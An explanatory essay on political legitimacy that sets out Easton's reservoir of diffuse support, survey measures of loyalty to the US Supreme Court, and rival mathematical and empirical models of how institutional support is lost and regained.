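# Legitimacy as a Reservoir: How Institutions Build, Use Up and Regain Public Support

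## What diffuse support is and how it is measured

Diffuse support is loyalty to an institution as such. A person who holds it believes that a court, a parliament or a central bank has the right to make decisions and should keep making them, even when its latest ones were bad. It differs from specific support, which is satisfaction with what the institution or its leaders have recently done. The political scientist David Easton, who developed the distinction in the 1960s, described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they dislike. This image is now a common way to explain how courts and governments survive unpopular acts.

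The American presidential election of 2000 depended on Florida, where counties were counting disputed ballots by different rules. In December the US Supreme Court stopped the recount by five votes to four in *Bush v. Gore*, which gave the state, and with it the presidency, to George W. Bush. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority, and many people criticised the ruling, as Oregon State University's textbook *Public Opinion* recounts. Al Gore said that he strongly disagreed with the court, but conceded the next day. In *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, Gibson and Caldeira (2011) report that they and a colleague had compared a survey from the height of the controversy with surveys from 1987 and 1995 and found no dip in the court's legitimacy. Other researchers they cite concluded that the election had, if anything, raised attachment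 to American political institutions.

Did the court draw on loyalty it had built up earlier, and if so, why had that loyalty not shrunk afterwards? The answer matters to any body that takes unpopular decisions without facing voters. It matters particularly for expert crisis governance, meaning rule in an emergency by unelected specialists, or by politicians who defer to them, under wider powers than usual. The claim that experts would use up finite, slow-to-return legitimacy if they governed a crisis over artificial intelligence by emergency measures assumes the whole reservoir picture, so it can be no sounder than the theory behind that picture.

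### Easton's scheme

Easton set out the theory in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). He treated politics as a system that takes in demands and support from the public and produces decisions, which he called outputs. People react to the outputs, and their reactions change the demands and support that the system receives next. In a passage quoted in Finifter's *Dimensions of Political Alienation* (1970), Easton warned that any system whose support falls below a necessary minimum is in danger and will eventually give way unless it finds a way to cope.

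In this scheme, specific support is a response to outputs, so it requires people to connect their own circumstances with what the authorities have done. Not everyone does this. Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, mentions peasants who would sooner blame fate or the weather than a distant ruler, so a bad harvest does not reduce their specific support for that ruler. Diffuse support attaches to what an institution is and stands for, so it does not require people to connect decisions with their effects.

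Easton also asked what people are supporting. He named three objects:

- The political community is the group of people who share a political life. A Belgian who wants Belgium to remain one country supports it, whatever he thinks of the constitution.
- The regime is the constitutional order. Arzheimer, in *Political Support*, a lecture outline of Easton's model, breaks it down into goals and values, norms, and the structure of roles, that is, the offices and what their holders may do.
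- The authorities are the people who hold the offices at the moment.

A supreme court is therefore both an institution within the regime and a set of justices who are authorities. Easton illustrated why this distinction matters with Watergate, which was then recent. Americans had stopped trusting one president, and he wondered whether they would soon stop trusting presidents in general. He remarked that the change in wording is small, but the leap can be traumatic for a political system. A year later, in *Theoretical Approaches to Political Support* (1976), he faulted the sociologist Talcott Parsons for not separating the objects of support.

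Diffuse support for a regime or its authorities has two main parts, legitimacy and trust. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed, because the institution fits the person's own values about how a country should be run. Trust is the expectation that the institution will act competently and fairly without supervision. A person may believe that a government has the right to rule but expect it to govern badly. Research on courts has largely ignored this distinction. Gibson and Caldeira, for instance, use "legitimacy", "diffuse support" and "institutional loyalty" interchangeably.

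Easton thought this loyalty came mainly from childhood. With Jack Dennis, he studied how children form an image of government long before they can judge a policy, and they expected this early attachment to last. But he also allowed that adults could slowly become attached to the system through years of tolerable government. The 1975 article cites strong evidence for this from West Germany, where Boynton and Loewenberg studied the growth of public support for parliament between 1951 and 1959. The adults of those years had grown up under the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic or Hitler, so they must have developed any loyalty to the Bundestag after childhood.

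### Four claims inside one image

The reservoir metaphor combines several empirical claims. Some could be true even if others are false, so it helps to consider them separately.

1. **There is a stock.** People hold an attitude to the institution that differs from their satisfaction with it and changes more slowly. This is false if professions of loyalty turn out to be satisfaction under another name.
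2. **The stock absorbs unpopular decisions.** People with more of it accept rulings they dislike more readily. This is false if they comply for some other reason, such as fear, habit or the lack of any way to resist.
3. **Decisions drain it.** Every unpopular act leaves less for the next one. This is false if loyalty comes through such acts intact, or if it grows when an institution uses its authority.
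4. **It refills.** After a loss, support climbs back towards its baseline, the level to which it tends to return. This is false if the loss is permanent.

Water in a tank does all of these things, so the image makes them seem like one claim. But a sea wall absorbs waves without getting any lower. If loyalty worked like the wall, an institution could rely on it repeatedly without using it up, and *Bush v. Gore* looks more like the wall than the tank. (The case is weak evidence on absorption, though, because Gore's voters had no obvious way to overturn the ruling and might have accepted it even without any loyalty to the court.) The warning about experts in an AI crisis holds only if support really is a stock that drains with use and refills slowly, and Easton's image doesn't specify how fast it refills.

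### What the surveys ask

Researchers have mostly had to measure diffuse support by asking people about their attitudes, because behaviour is a poor guide to it. Acts of disloyalty are one possible measure. Finifter pointed to the number of Americans who formally renounced their citizenship, which rose from 149 in 1950 to 679 in 1968. This is an objective count, but even the 1968 figure was only 0.57 per 100,000 people of voting age, far too few to show how the rest of the public felt. Compliance is also a poor measure. Easton observed that obedience reflects a favourable view only where nobody is coercing people, and that citizens who disobey one law they hate may still be loyal to the legislature that passed it.

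A standard way to measure diffuse support for the US Supreme Court is to ask people what they would do to the court if it became unpopular. In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson used three statements in a survey of 1,013 Americans in February 2023. One says that if the court began to make many decisions that most people disagree with, it might be better to abolish it. Another proposes removing justices whose decisions are consistently unpopular. The third proposes making the court less independent so that it listens more to what people want. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and disagreement counts as loyalty. People answered the three fairly consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually has a maximum of 1, was 0.77), and the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.55.

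Other surveys include more direct questions about the court's powers. *Question Wording for Survey Items*, an appendix on a 2005 survey of legal elites, includes the statement that Congress should take away the court's right to decide certain controversial issues. It also includes one where agreement indicates loyalty, that the court should have the right to say what the Constitution means even when most people disagree. Mixing the two kinds of statement is good practice because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and on Gibson's three statements that habit would look like disloyalty.

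News reports seldom use questions of this kind. They usually report confidence, trust or job approval, the last of which is close to a pure measure of specific support. For years scholars treated confidence as a measure of legitimacy. *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2003) compared it with several other measures in a 2001 national survey. Answers about confidence in the court's leaders mixed short-term and long-term judgements, and satisfaction with the court's current performance had the greater influence. A fall in confidence may therefore mean only that people are unhappy with the court's performance this year. Trust questions have a similar weakness, and most research on central banks has to rely on them.

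Two invented respondents, Ruth and Paul, show how far the measures can diverge. Ruth thinks the court's recent rulings are dreadful but would defend its right to make them. Paul is delighted with the rulings but thinks judges should do as the public wants. The table shows their answers to Gibson's statements, scored from 0 for strong agreement to 1 for strong disagreement, and each person's average.

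| Question | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the court if it makes many unpopular decisions | Strongly disagrees (1) | Neither (0.5) |
| Remove justices who are consistently unpopular | Disagrees (0.75) | Agrees (0.25) |
| Make the court less independent | Disagrees (0.75) | Agrees (0.25) |
| **Diffuse support, average** | **0.83** | **0.33** |
| Approves of the way the court does its job | No | Yes |
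| Confidence in the court's leaders | Hardly any | A great deal |

Suppose Paul supports a court because he likes its rulings, while Ruth dislikes its rulings but accepts its authority. A pollster who asks about approval or confidence will count Paul as a supporter and Ruth as a critic. But on Easton's theory, Ruth will stand by the court when it next rules against her, and Paul will support it only as long as its rulings suit him. If a run of bad decisions leads many more people to share Ruth's view, approval will collapse but diffuse support will be as high as before.

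The loyalty items also have limits. Because they concern drastic remedies, they measure hostility better than degrees of warmth, and an answer of "neither agree nor disagree" is hard to interpret. In 2020, before the abortion ruling that damaged the court's standing, 37.5% of self-described Democrats and 29.2% of self-described Republicans gave no loyal answer to any of Gibson's three statements. Those are large minorities for an institution known for its deep reservoir of support. Some of these respondents were presumably indifferent rather than hostile, but the figures do not show how many.

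### Can data tell the two kinds of support apart?

Ruth and Paul are invented, and critics have long doubted that real people's opinions divide so neatly. Easton's distinction depends on why a person supports an institution, but a survey records only whether they do. Davidson and Parker, in work on Congress that Easton cites, conceded that such motives would be hard to detect and decided to measure support without them. If researchers cannot separate loyalty from satisfaction in data, the first of the four claims is empty, and so are the other three, which depend on it.

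The early evidence was mixed. In a 1970 study of legislatures, Patterson, Wahlke and Boynton found that specific and diffuse support were not strongly related, which supported Easton's distinction between them. That same year, Edward Muller found that people's views of the authorities' performance were correlated with their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Citrin and Elkins argued that in Britain, answers to questions about political trust were strongly influenced by opinions of whoever was in office.

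Pool (1974), in *The Discriminability and Dimensionality of Political Support*, used an instrument that he and Muller had designed. Interviewers questioned 259 people in a conservative West German village, a left-wing working-class district and a university known for its radicals. Respondents rated the police, judges, administrative officials, members of the Bundestag and civil servants for trustworthiness, then for fairness, then for the quality of their work. This order should have encouraged people to give all five groups similar marks on each quality. Instead, the three marks for any one group were closer together than the five marks on any one quality, so respondents distinguished between institutions better than between the qualities of a single institution. This supports Easton's distinction between objects of support but counts against his distinction between kinds of support, since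 a judgement of someone's work ought to be more specific than a judgement of his trustworthiness. I would treat the result with caution because the sample was small and deliberately overrepresented opponents of the system, and none of the three ratings measured whether people thought the institution should exist.

The West German panel of 1974–76 was a more direct test because the same people were interviewed twice. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* uses its data to test three hypotheses. The independence hypothesis is that people acquire their attitude to the political system early in life and that it resists change in adulthood. The social learning hypothesis is that this attitude responds to satisfaction with the government of the day. The structuring hypothesis is that people who think well of the system judge its current government more kindly as a result. The data did not support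 the independence hypothesis but gave some support to each of the other two, so attitudes to the system and satisfaction with the government may well influence each other. Two interviews in one country over two years count against the idea that loyalty is fixed in childhood, but they cannot establish how strong the influence is or how long it lasts.

Easton's defenders can reply that the critics have often measured the wrong thing. Easton himself made this point about Murphy and Tanenhaus, two pioneers of research on the Supreme Court. They defined diffuse support as the belief that a court does its job impartially and competently, and found that it was more closely related to opinions on policy than they had expected. The close link is unsurprising if, as is arguable, judging how well a court does its job is already a form of specific support. Questions about abolishing or weakening the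 court separate the two kinds of support better. If the answers reflected only satisfaction with the court, supporters of the two parties would probably answer differently, but in Gibson's 2020 survey the correlation between party and diffuse support was only 0.07. It was stronger after the 2022 abortion ruling.

The newest test, *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026), is much larger, with 34,094 respondents across 29 waves of a German panel from October 2016 to October 2024. It compared Easton's two kinds of support with the political scientist Pippa Norris's single continuum, which runs from approval of officeholders (most specific) to national identity (most diffuse). The eight survey questions ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor, through trust in government and parliament, to rejection of dictatorship, rejection of rule by experts, and identification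 with Germany. A single dimension fitted the answers best, and a second explained only about 6% more of the variation. Data from 31 European countries gave much the same results.

This favours Norris less decisively than it seems to. The two trust questions loaded strongly on the common dimension, at 0.89 and 0.85, but the three most diffuse questions loaded at only 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24. The square of a loading gives the share of variation explained, so the common dimension accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any of these three. Menzner and Schweizer allow that a second, more diffuse dimension may exist which current questions fail to pick up, partly because few people will tell an interviewer that they would like a dictatorship. The diffuse attitudes were also steadier over the eight years than satisfaction with the government and the chancellor, which fluctuated, especially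 during the Covid pandemic and after the change of cabinet in 2021.

Menzner and Schweizer also followed individuals over time. A person who was less satisfied than usual at one interview was usually also lower than usual on some other kind of support at the next, and unusually low support of that kind also predicted later dissatisfaction, much as in the panel of the 1970s. An unusual drop of one standard deviation in satisfaction with the chancellor predicted a later drop of 0.147 in trust in parliament, while the same drop in trust in parliament predicted a later drop of 0.035 in satisfaction with the chancellor. The links also depended on the period. Satisfaction with democracy and rejection of dictatorship moved together under Olaf Scholz but not under his predecessor, Angela Merkel.

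In their last test, Menzner and Schweizer examined whether earlier satisfaction protects trust when people later become dissatisfied, and they found little effect. When satisfaction with the chancellor fell by one standard deviation, trust in parliament fell by 0.16 among people whose earlier satisfaction had been average, and by 0.15 among people who had been distinctly more satisfied. However, they measured the reservoir by a person's satisfaction over the previous three waves, which is a record of past specific support, while Easton's reservoir holds loyalty. The result is evidence against the idea that a few good years protect an institution from a bad one. It doesn't show whether people like Ruth, who are loyal and dissatisfied at once, accept decisions that others would resist.

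The reservoir theory requires satisfaction and loyalty to be distinct but connected, so that changes in one slowly affect the other. If satisfaction never affected loyalty, as the independence hypothesis holds, neither a run of unpopular decisions nor a run of good ones could change the stock of support. The German evidence is compatible with a slow connection, but models of decline and recovery disagree about how strong the effect is and how quickly it occurs.

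## Rival models of how support falls and recovers

A short equation can add the refill rate missing from Easton's image of a reservoir. It also separates several quantities that people tend to treat as one when they say an institution is using up its legitimacy.

### The reservoir as an equation

Let S be an institution's diffuse support this year, as the percentage of the public that is loyal to it. Next year's support is then

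S + r(B − S) − cn

B is the baseline, and r is the share of the gap between support and baseline that closes in a year. Each unpopular decision lowers support by c points, and the institution makes n such decisions a year.

Suppose that r is 0.15 and that the institution, now 20 points below its baseline, stops making unpopular decisions. It regains 3 points in the first year, which leaves a gap of 17, and 2.55 points in the second. Every year multiplies the gap by 1 − r, so after t years the gap is (1 − r)^t times its original size. The half-life is the time in which the institution makes good half of a loss. Setting (1 − r)^t equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

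half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r)

which is about 4.3 years when r is 0.15. The size of the loss makes no difference.

An institution that keeps making unpopular decisions at a constant rate doesn't lose support for ever, because the yearly refill grows as the gap widens. Support stops changing when the refill, r(B − S), equals the yearly cost, cn. This happens at

steady state = B − cn/r

Now suppose that people stop tolerating unpopular decisions once support drops below some floor, F. The steady state must be no lower than F, so the institution can afford at most

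r(B − F)/c

unpopular decisions a year. With a baseline of 60, a floor of 40, an r of 0.15 and a cost of 2 points per decision, the limit is 1.5 decisions a year. At two a year, support would head for 33 and pass the floor in the ninth year. These numbers are illustrative and come from no survey. The table keeps the other values fixed and changes only r.

| Share of the gap that closes each year (r) | Half-life of a loss | Steady state at one unpopular decision a year | Most unpopular decisions a year |
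|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.5 years | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.3 years | 46.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 years | 53.3 | 3 |

The yearly limit is a poor guide to a short emergency. An institution at its baseline of 60 has 20 points to spare, enough for ten unpopular decisions in quick succession whatever the value of r. The refill rate affects how quickly support recovers afterwards. At 0.15, support would climb from 40 to 50 in 4.3 years and to 55 in 8.5, so the institution would have less to spare if a second emergency came in the meantime.

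Many disputes about legitimacy are about the values of these letters. Someone who calls legitimacy finite and slow to return is claiming that c is well above zero and r is small. If r were zero, the institution would never get more than the ten decisions. If c were zero, support would be like the sea wall. A decision might also lower B, making the loss permanent even if r is high.

Not all scholars who use the word "reservoir" assume that each unpopular ruling drains support. In *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court*, Gibson and Nelson describe the conventional theory as one in which the reservoir keeps dissatisfaction from lowering legitimacy. Under that theory, an ordinary unpopular ruling barely lowers legitimacy.

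### The price of a decision

In 1992, the political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that the Supreme Court can persuade people to accept a policy they would otherwise reject, but risks its own standing by doing so, because people can then judge the court by their feelings about the policy. He called this the political capital hypothesis and tested it on a single class of undergraduates.

In February 2020, Fontana and Krewson (2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans for *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*. They told 281 people that the Supreme Court had just upheld affirmative action, the practice of considering race in university admissions, and put the same questions to 285 others who had read nothing about a ruling. Republicans who read about the decision were more likely than other Republicans to see the court as political and out of touch, and to say that a presidential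 candidate's choice of justices mattered to their vote. Democrats who read about it thought no better of the court than other Democrats did. This is consistent with a negativity bias, in which people react more strongly to rulings they dislike than to rulings they like.

The experiment is weaker evidence about diffuse support than about the court's image. One question concerned loyalty in Easton's sense, asking whether to reduce the court's right to decide controversial issues, but Fontana and Krewson's summary of the harm lists no change on it. People answered just after reading about the ruling, so the results don't show how long the damage lasts.

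It is a simplification to assume that each decision reduces support by the same amount. Johnson and Martin (1998), in *The public's conditional response to Supreme Court decisions*, argue that the court may shift public opinion when it first rules on a prominent issue but has little influence when it rules on the same issue again. They studied opinions about the issue, but if opinions of the court behave similarly, the court would lose the most support after the first ruling in a series, and a simple count of decisions would exaggerate the damage from later ones.

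### How support can stay high

If bad news counts for more than good news, it's odd that courts have any support left. Mondak and Smithey (1997), in *The dynamics of public support for the supreme court*, took up this puzzle. They started from four findings that earlier research on the court had suggested:

1. The court's decisions agree with public opinion more often than they conflict with it.
2. People's reactions to decisions affect how much they support the court later.
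3. Negative reactions have a stronger effect than positive ones.
4. Support regenerates, because people link the court with basic democratic values.

These findings seemed to conflict with the observed pattern, in which public support for the court tended to be high and fairly stable. Suppose a hypothetical court starts with 60 percent support and makes ten decisions a year that the public notices, eight welcome and two unwelcome, and each unwelcome decision lowers support by 2 points. If each welcome decision adds 0.4 points, the court loses 0.8 points a year and falls to 40 percent in 25 years. If each adds 0.6 points, the court gains 0.8 points a year and reaches 100 percent in 50 years. Support holds steady only if each welcome decision adds exactly 0.5 points, and nothing in the first three findings makes that likely.

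Regeneration removes the need for such a coincidence. With an r of 0.15 and a baseline of 60, the court in the losing case settles at about 55, and the court in the winning case at about 65. A lasting imbalance between good and bad reactions changes the level at which support settles, but support no longer drifts without limit. Mondak and Smithey built a model on the four findings, analysed and estimated it, and concluded that an active and occasionally controversial court can keep support both high and stable.

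This shows only that regeneration could explain the pattern. Total support can also look steady because a ruling that angers one party pleases the other. Negativity bias makes it unlikely that these effects cancel exactly, but they might nearly cancel for a long time if a court mostly agrees with the public. To find out whether support regenerates, researchers would have to follow the people who withdrew it and see whether they came back.

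Gibson gives two reasons why they might. One is that the shock fades as people forget the ruling or hear other news. The other, which gives values-based regeneration its name, is a psychological need for consistency. People who believe in democracy and the rule of law find it uncomfortable to reject one of democracy's main institutions, so they gradually come to accept the court again. Forgetting should restore support among anyone who withdrew it, whereas the need for consistency should work mainly on people with strong democratic commitments and do little for an institution that the public doesn't associate with democracy. In Gibson's 2023 survey, after the abortion ruling, support for the court was closely tied to democratic values but had not clearly recovered.

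The theory also suggests that the baseline is in more danger from a decision that makes an institution look undemocratic than from one that people merely dislike. If loyalty grows back from democratic values, people could reject an institution that looks undemocratic without contradicting those values.

### Democratic capital

Mondak and Smithey's model takes the public's democratic values as given. *Democratic Capital* (2006), by the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, models how a country might acquire them. It treats attachment to democracy as a stock that runs from 0 to 1. The stock rises by a fixed share of its distance from 1 in each year of democracy and falls by the same share of its current level in each year of autocracy. This is the reservoir equation with a baseline of 1 in a democracy and 0 in an autocracy, and with no loss of support from decisions of any kind.

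They estimated the yearly share from the political history of about 150 countries over as much as 150 years. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 6%, which give half-lives of about 69 and 11 years. At the 6% rate, Sweden, democratic without a break from 1910, had nearly reached the maximum by 2000, but at 1% it still had 40% of the way to go. Spain built up its stock under a constitutional monarchy from 1876 until the coup of 1923 and added a little under the Second Republic. Franco's 36-year rule would then have destroyed about nine-tenths of the stock at the 6% rate, or about three-tenths at 1%.

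Democracies with more democratic capital were less likely to collapse, and autocracies with more of it were more likely to fall. Persson and Tabellini explain this with a game in which each citizen decides whether to help resist a coup. Resisting has a personal cost, which the citizen can only estimate. It brings a benefit, b, only if the coup fails, and the chance of that equals the share of citizens who resist. In equilibrium, citizens resist if they estimate the cost at less than b/2. The cut-off is half of b because a citizen whose estimate is exactly at that point expects about half of the others to resist. Democratic capital raises b, so more citizens resist and the coup is more likely to fail.

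The stock is a count of democratic years, with recent years given more weight. Persson and Tabellini checked it against the World Values Survey of the late 1990s. Across about 60 countries, people with more democratic capital agreed more strongly that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. But the count treats well-governed and badly governed years alike, so it can't be used to test whether unpopular decisions reduce support. It also applies to whole regimes, and a court or an agency may gain and lose support much faster.

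### The learning model

People may treat each event as evidence of what an institution is like. In this learning model, loyalty is not a stock that the institution uses up by acting.

In the simplest version, support equals the share of good outcomes in the institution's record. An old institution with 30 good outcomes in 40 has 75% support. After five bad outcomes in a row, its record is 30 in 45 and its support falls to 67%. A new institution with 3 good outcomes in 4 also starts at 75%, but after the same five failures its record is 3 in 9 and its support falls to 33%. The old institution loses less support because people have more evidence about it, not because it has a special fund of loyalty.

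In this model, support does not recover with time alone, because a year without successes or failures adds no evidence. Both institutions would need 15 successes to return to 75%, three for every failure, but the new one would recover faster at first. Five successes would raise its support from 33% to 57%, and the old one's only from 67% to 70%.

The model also makes different predictions about which decisions do harm. An unpopular ruling lowers support only if people take it as a sign of incompetence or bias, so a court that disappoints the majority for reasons people accept might lose no support. Failures at the expected rate do no harm either, because people who already expect one bad outcome in four will not, on average, change their opinion when they get one in four.

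Research on courts has its own version of this model, which Gibson, Pereira and Ziegler (2017), in *Updating Supreme Court Legitimacy*, call "rule, learn, update". The court decides a case, and people hear about it from the media, compare the ruling with their own preferences and revise their view of the court's legitimacy. Some researchers add that people place themselves and the court on a scale from liberal to conservative and adjust their loyalty as the distance changes. Gibson, Pereira and Ziegler tested the steps of this ideological version on a national sample and concluded that it does not fit American politics. Most people have little grasp of ideology and don't hear about most rulings. The second objection applies to the reservoir model too, since a decision nobody hears about can't reduce support. In either model, n should count only decisions that the public notices.

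Many researchers believe that people keep a running tally, a summary judgement of an institution that they adjust with each new event, and then forget the events themselves. This complicates the idea that support regenerates because people forget. Forgetting a ruling repairs support only if voters' opinion of the institution also recovers. If they keep the lower opinion, forgetting preserves the damage, because they no longer remember the reasons for it and so can't reconsider them. Gibson includes both processes in his account, and which one prevails is an empirical question.

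It is also hard to tell the learning model from the reservoir model once people discount old events. Suppose someone gives the institution's latest performance, x, a weight of r and his previous opinion, S, a weight of 1 − r. His new opinion is S + r(x − S), which is the refill term of the reservoir equation with recent performance in place of the baseline. A slow recovery after a crisis would therefore fit both models. They make different predictions only when the institution does nothing of note after the crisis or keeps performing badly. If support recovers anyway, people are returning to an old loyalty, as the reservoir model predicts.

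### The threshold model

In the threshold model, disappointments do not affect loyalty until enough of them accumulate. In his more recent work on the abortion ruling, Gibson describes diffuse support as "sticky". People who dislike a decision first become less satisfied with the court's performance, while their loyalty barely changes. Dissatisfaction builds over the years until a blockbuster event leads some of them to reconsider their loyalty.

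He tested part of this with an experiment in which people read about a hypothetical ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions across the country. Satisfaction with the court changed significantly, but diffuse support hardly changed, even among those who disliked the ruling. That result fits a threshold that most people had not reached, but it fits a sea wall equally well. The evidence for a delayed break is that satisfaction and loyalty were more closely related in surveys taken after the 2022 ruling than in surveys taken before it. Different people answered each time, so the comparison can't show whether anyone accumulated grievances and then gave up on the court.

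If people withdraw support only after a threshold number of disappointments, an institution could make four unpopular decisions, find its diffuse support undamaged, and wrongly conclude that a fifth would be safe. Falling satisfaction would be the only warning. The danger depends on how similar people's thresholds are. Support collapses all at once if everyone tolerates four disappointments and gives up at the fifth. But if a tenth of supporters give up at the first disappointment, another tenth at the second, and so on, each decision reduces support by the same amount, and the national figures look exactly like those of a reservoir draining at a constant rate. Only repeated interviews with the same people could then distinguish the threshold model from the reservoir model.

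The model explains less about recovery. Loyalty might return as soon as a few grievances fade, or people who have turned against an institution might demand far more before they trust it again.

### The exercise model

On some accounts, authority gets stronger with use, as a muscle does. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly objected, in *Against Parsimony*, to treating public spirit as a scarce resource that a society should use sparingly, because it weakens when it isn't used. He added that it also runs short when governments rely on it too much, so his argument supports moderate rather than constant use.

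The exercise model holds that an institution gains authority by using its powers well and loses authority by leaving them idle. Carrubba and Gabel, in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, model international courts, which can rule against governments but cannot enforce their rulings. One possible mechanism for such courts is that compliance with current rulings makes later compliance more likely, because a government that has seen others comply has more reason to think that defiance would isolate it. A court that avoided every difficult case would give governments no such evidence of compliance.

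Positivity theory holds that contact with a court's symbols, such as the robes and the courtroom, reinforces loyalty even among people who dislike the ruling. A controversial case would then both displease people and remind them why courts deserve respect. In the reservoir equation, c would be the support lost through displeasure minus the support gained from the reminder. If the gain is larger, c is negative and the steady state, B − cn/r, lies above the baseline, so the institution would gain support from decisions that people disliked. The Supreme Court's undiminished legitimacy after *Bush v. Gore* is compatible with this, as is the growth of West German support for the Bundestag in the 1950s, although the learning model explains the Bundestag just as easily.

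The model needs a standard for using authority "well" that is independent of changes in support, such as whether the institution followed fair procedures or whether its policy worked. If good use is inferred from rising support and bad use from falling support, no evidence could count against the model. Cause and effect are also easy to confuse, since institutions that already have plenty of support can risk using their powers more often.

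### What the models predict

A quiet period after a loss of support is the most useful test of these models. Support should recover by itself if the reservoir model is right, stay where it is if people are learning from the institution's record, and fall further if authority weakens when it isn't used. The table shows this and the other main differences. Democratic capital has a separate row because it applies only to regimes, while the other models also apply to single institutions.

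| Model | Repeated unpopular decisions | Old and new institutions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir with regeneration | Each costs about the same. Support settles at a lower level, and below the floor if decisions are too frequent. | A new institution is weaker if it has less support in stock, or if people don't link it with democratic values. | Starts without any action by the institution, fast at first and then slower. |
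| Democratic capital | No effect unless the regime changes. | Long-established democracies are much safer than young ones. | Takes decades of democratic rule. |
| Learning | Harmful only if people see them as evidence of incompetence or bias. Each further failure then changes opinion a little less. | The same failures damage a new institution far more. | Requires good outcomes. A quiet period changes nothing. |
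| Threshold | Little loss of loyalty at first, then possibly a sudden one. | A new institution starts without grievances against it, while an old one may be close to the limit. | Unclear. Possibly slow, if grievances must fade first. |
| Exercise | Support grows if the institution uses its powers well and falls if it uses them badly. | A new institution must act to gain authority, and an old one loses authority through disuse. | Comes from further successful use. A quiet period makes the loss worse. |

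## How support helps unpopular rulings to stand

These models describe how decisions affect support. The reservoir image also includes the claim that support helps unpopular decisions to survive. If that claim is false, losing support does an institution little practical harm, and it hardly matters how fast the support returns.

### From dislike to acceptance

People accept a ruling when they treat it as settled, even if they think it is wrong. They can also reject a ruling without breaking any law. For example, after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools, some Americans put up signs calling for the impeachment of Chief Justice Earl Warren. President Franklin Roosevelt had earlier tried to pack the court with extra justices because of its rulings on his New Deal.

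Suppose the court rules against Ruth, the invented respondent who thinks its recent decisions are dreadful but defends its right to make them. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Losing, but Accepting*, suggest that a reaction like hers goes through several steps:

1. She hears the result and dislikes it.
2. Her first impulse is to look for a way to reverse it.
3. If she also thinks about the court, she asks how the justices reached their decision and whether they were fair.
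4. If she believes that they were, she concludes that the ruling should stand.

Paul, who thinks judges should do what the public wants, would probably stop at step 2. Loyalty makes a difference only at step 3, so something has to remind Ruth of her loyalty before she decides how to respond.

According to positivity theory, which Gibson and Caldeira proposed in 2009, a court's symbols do this. Judges wear robes, sit on a raised bench and are called "your honor", often in a building that looks like a temple. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson explain the effect with a psychological theory that separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, conscious thinking. The sight of a robe or a gavel sets off learned associations within a few hundred milliseconds. Most Americans associate these symbols with law and fairness, so their conscious thinking about the ruling starts with those ideas already in mind.

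Positivity theory also holds that people reward a court for a pleasing decision more than they punish it for a displeasing one. This seems to contradict the negativity bias in the affirmative action experiment, where the ruling lowered Republicans' opinion of the court but did not raise Democrats'. Gibson and colleagues reply that negativity bias is a general human tendency, while their theory concerns the setting in which people encounter court rulings. The reply is at least compatible with that experiment, because Fontana and Krewson described the ruling in two sentences of plain text, without symbols or legal reasoning. But people often learn about real rulings from equally bare headlines.

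### An experiment with robes and gavels

Gibson, Lodge and Woodson tested the effect of court symbols on a national sample of people born in the United States. Each respondent chose the most important of three issues: warrantless searches of internet activity, sales tax on internet purchases, and automatic citizenship for children born in the country to foreigners and illegal immigrants. Respondents gave their own view on the issue and then read that the Supreme Court had decided it the other way. A random half saw the announcement with pictures of a gavel, the court's building and the nine justices in their robes, while the others saw it with abstract shapes of similar form.

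Four questions then measured whether people accepted the decision. Of those who answered, 74.5% said they would support a constitutional amendment to overturn it, 68.7% thought people should challenge it, and 67.7% wanted more justices who agreed with them. Most people sided with the court only on whether to remove the justices who had voted against their view, and even there 42.7% favoured removal. Loyalty to the court did not stop most losers from wanting to fight the decision, but this was a hard test, since everyone had lost on an issue they had picked as important.

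Loyalty still made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most loyal people scored 0.38 higher on acceptance than the least loyal, after allowing for the strength of their opinion on the issue and other factors. That is twice the standard deviation of the acceptance score. The pictures had no overall effect (−0.02, which could easily be chance).

The overall result was null because the pictures affected different people in opposite ways. About a third of the sample heard news of the court at least "somewhat often", and the pictures made no clear difference to them. The table shows the average acceptance among the other two-thirds, grouped by how many of four questions about the court they had answered loyally before the experiment.

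| Loyal answers | People | Acceptance with abstract shapes | Acceptance with court symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 242 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 118 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 84 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 82 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Among people who saw the shapes, those with four loyal answers were only slightly more accepting than those with none. Among people who saw the symbols, the gap was more than three times as wide. A regression with a finer measure of loyalty showed a similar but weaker pattern. The estimated effect of loyalty on acceptance was 0.28 without the symbols and 0.43 with them. It was also 0.43 for people who followed news of the court and saw only shapes. Among inattentive people, seeing a few pictures therefore strengthened the effect of loyalty about as much as regular news seems to for others.

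The symbols also made people with little loyalty more hostile to the ruling. Gibson and colleagues suggest that some Americans see the law as a threat, and that a gavel reminds them of that threat. More than half of the inattentive people gave at most one loyal answer, so the harm slightly outweighed the benefit. An institution with many opponents might do better to announce an unpopular decision without such symbols.

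This result shows that symbols bring existing attitudes to mind, whether friendly or hostile, which is narrower than what positivity theory requires. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson measured loyalty at the start of the survey, before anyone saw a picture, so the experiment can't show whether symbols add to the stock of support, as the exercise model requires.

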